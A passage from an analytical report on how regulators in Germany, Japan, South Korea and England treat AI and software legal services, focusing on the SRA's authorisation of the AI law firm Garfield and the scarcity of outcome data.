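Germany reserves far more legal work for lawyers than England does, but a federal court there still allowed Smartlaw against the bar's wishes, so a broad statute has not completely barred software. In Japan a ministry answered the legal question. In South Korea the bar decided whom to pursue, and the service closed. This pattern fits the fear of regulatory capture, but the evidence is only one product in each country. The products also carry different risks, since a tool that assembles standard contracts is safer than a chatbot that answers any question from anyone.

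England also shows that a regulator separate from the profession is not necessarily liberal. In Mazur, the SRA and the Law Society argued for the stricter view, which the High Court accepted but which ultimately lost. The SRA had authorised Garfield a few months before the High Court's decision. A regulator can be open to a new company that brings it a plan while defending an old rule that burdens everyone else.

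Outcome data are scarce everywhere. The SRA received 42 reports of AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette, and some investigations are continuing. The reports depend on judges and solicitors noticing a problem, so they don't show how often errors occur. They also concern ordinary firms' use of AI, so they aren't evidence for or against firms like Garfield. Young says that 70 to 80 percent of Garfield's letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution, but that this is common at other firms, so the figure doesn't show whether Garfield does better or worse.

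The British government's new programme to help companies test AI may produce a little more evidence. Legal services is its first sector, according to *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026). Unlike Utah's sandboxes, the programme doesn't waive any rules, and taking part doesn't count as approval. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) can already waive its own rules, and in April 2025 it allowed solicitors at a company called Valla to handle claims with the help of AI for two years. The SRA also argued in its *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* that a legal sandbox should build evidence for the whole market.

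The SRA could start with Garfield, which has to answer its questions as a condition of authorisation. It could compare a few hundred of the firm's claims with similar ones from ordinary solicitors and from people representing themselves, and count how many the courts rejected for faulty papers, how many creditors recovered their money, and how many debtors received a demand for money they did not owe. The last figure matters because the debtor is not Garfield's client, never agreed to deal with an AI system, and may pay a mistaken demand to avoid going to court.
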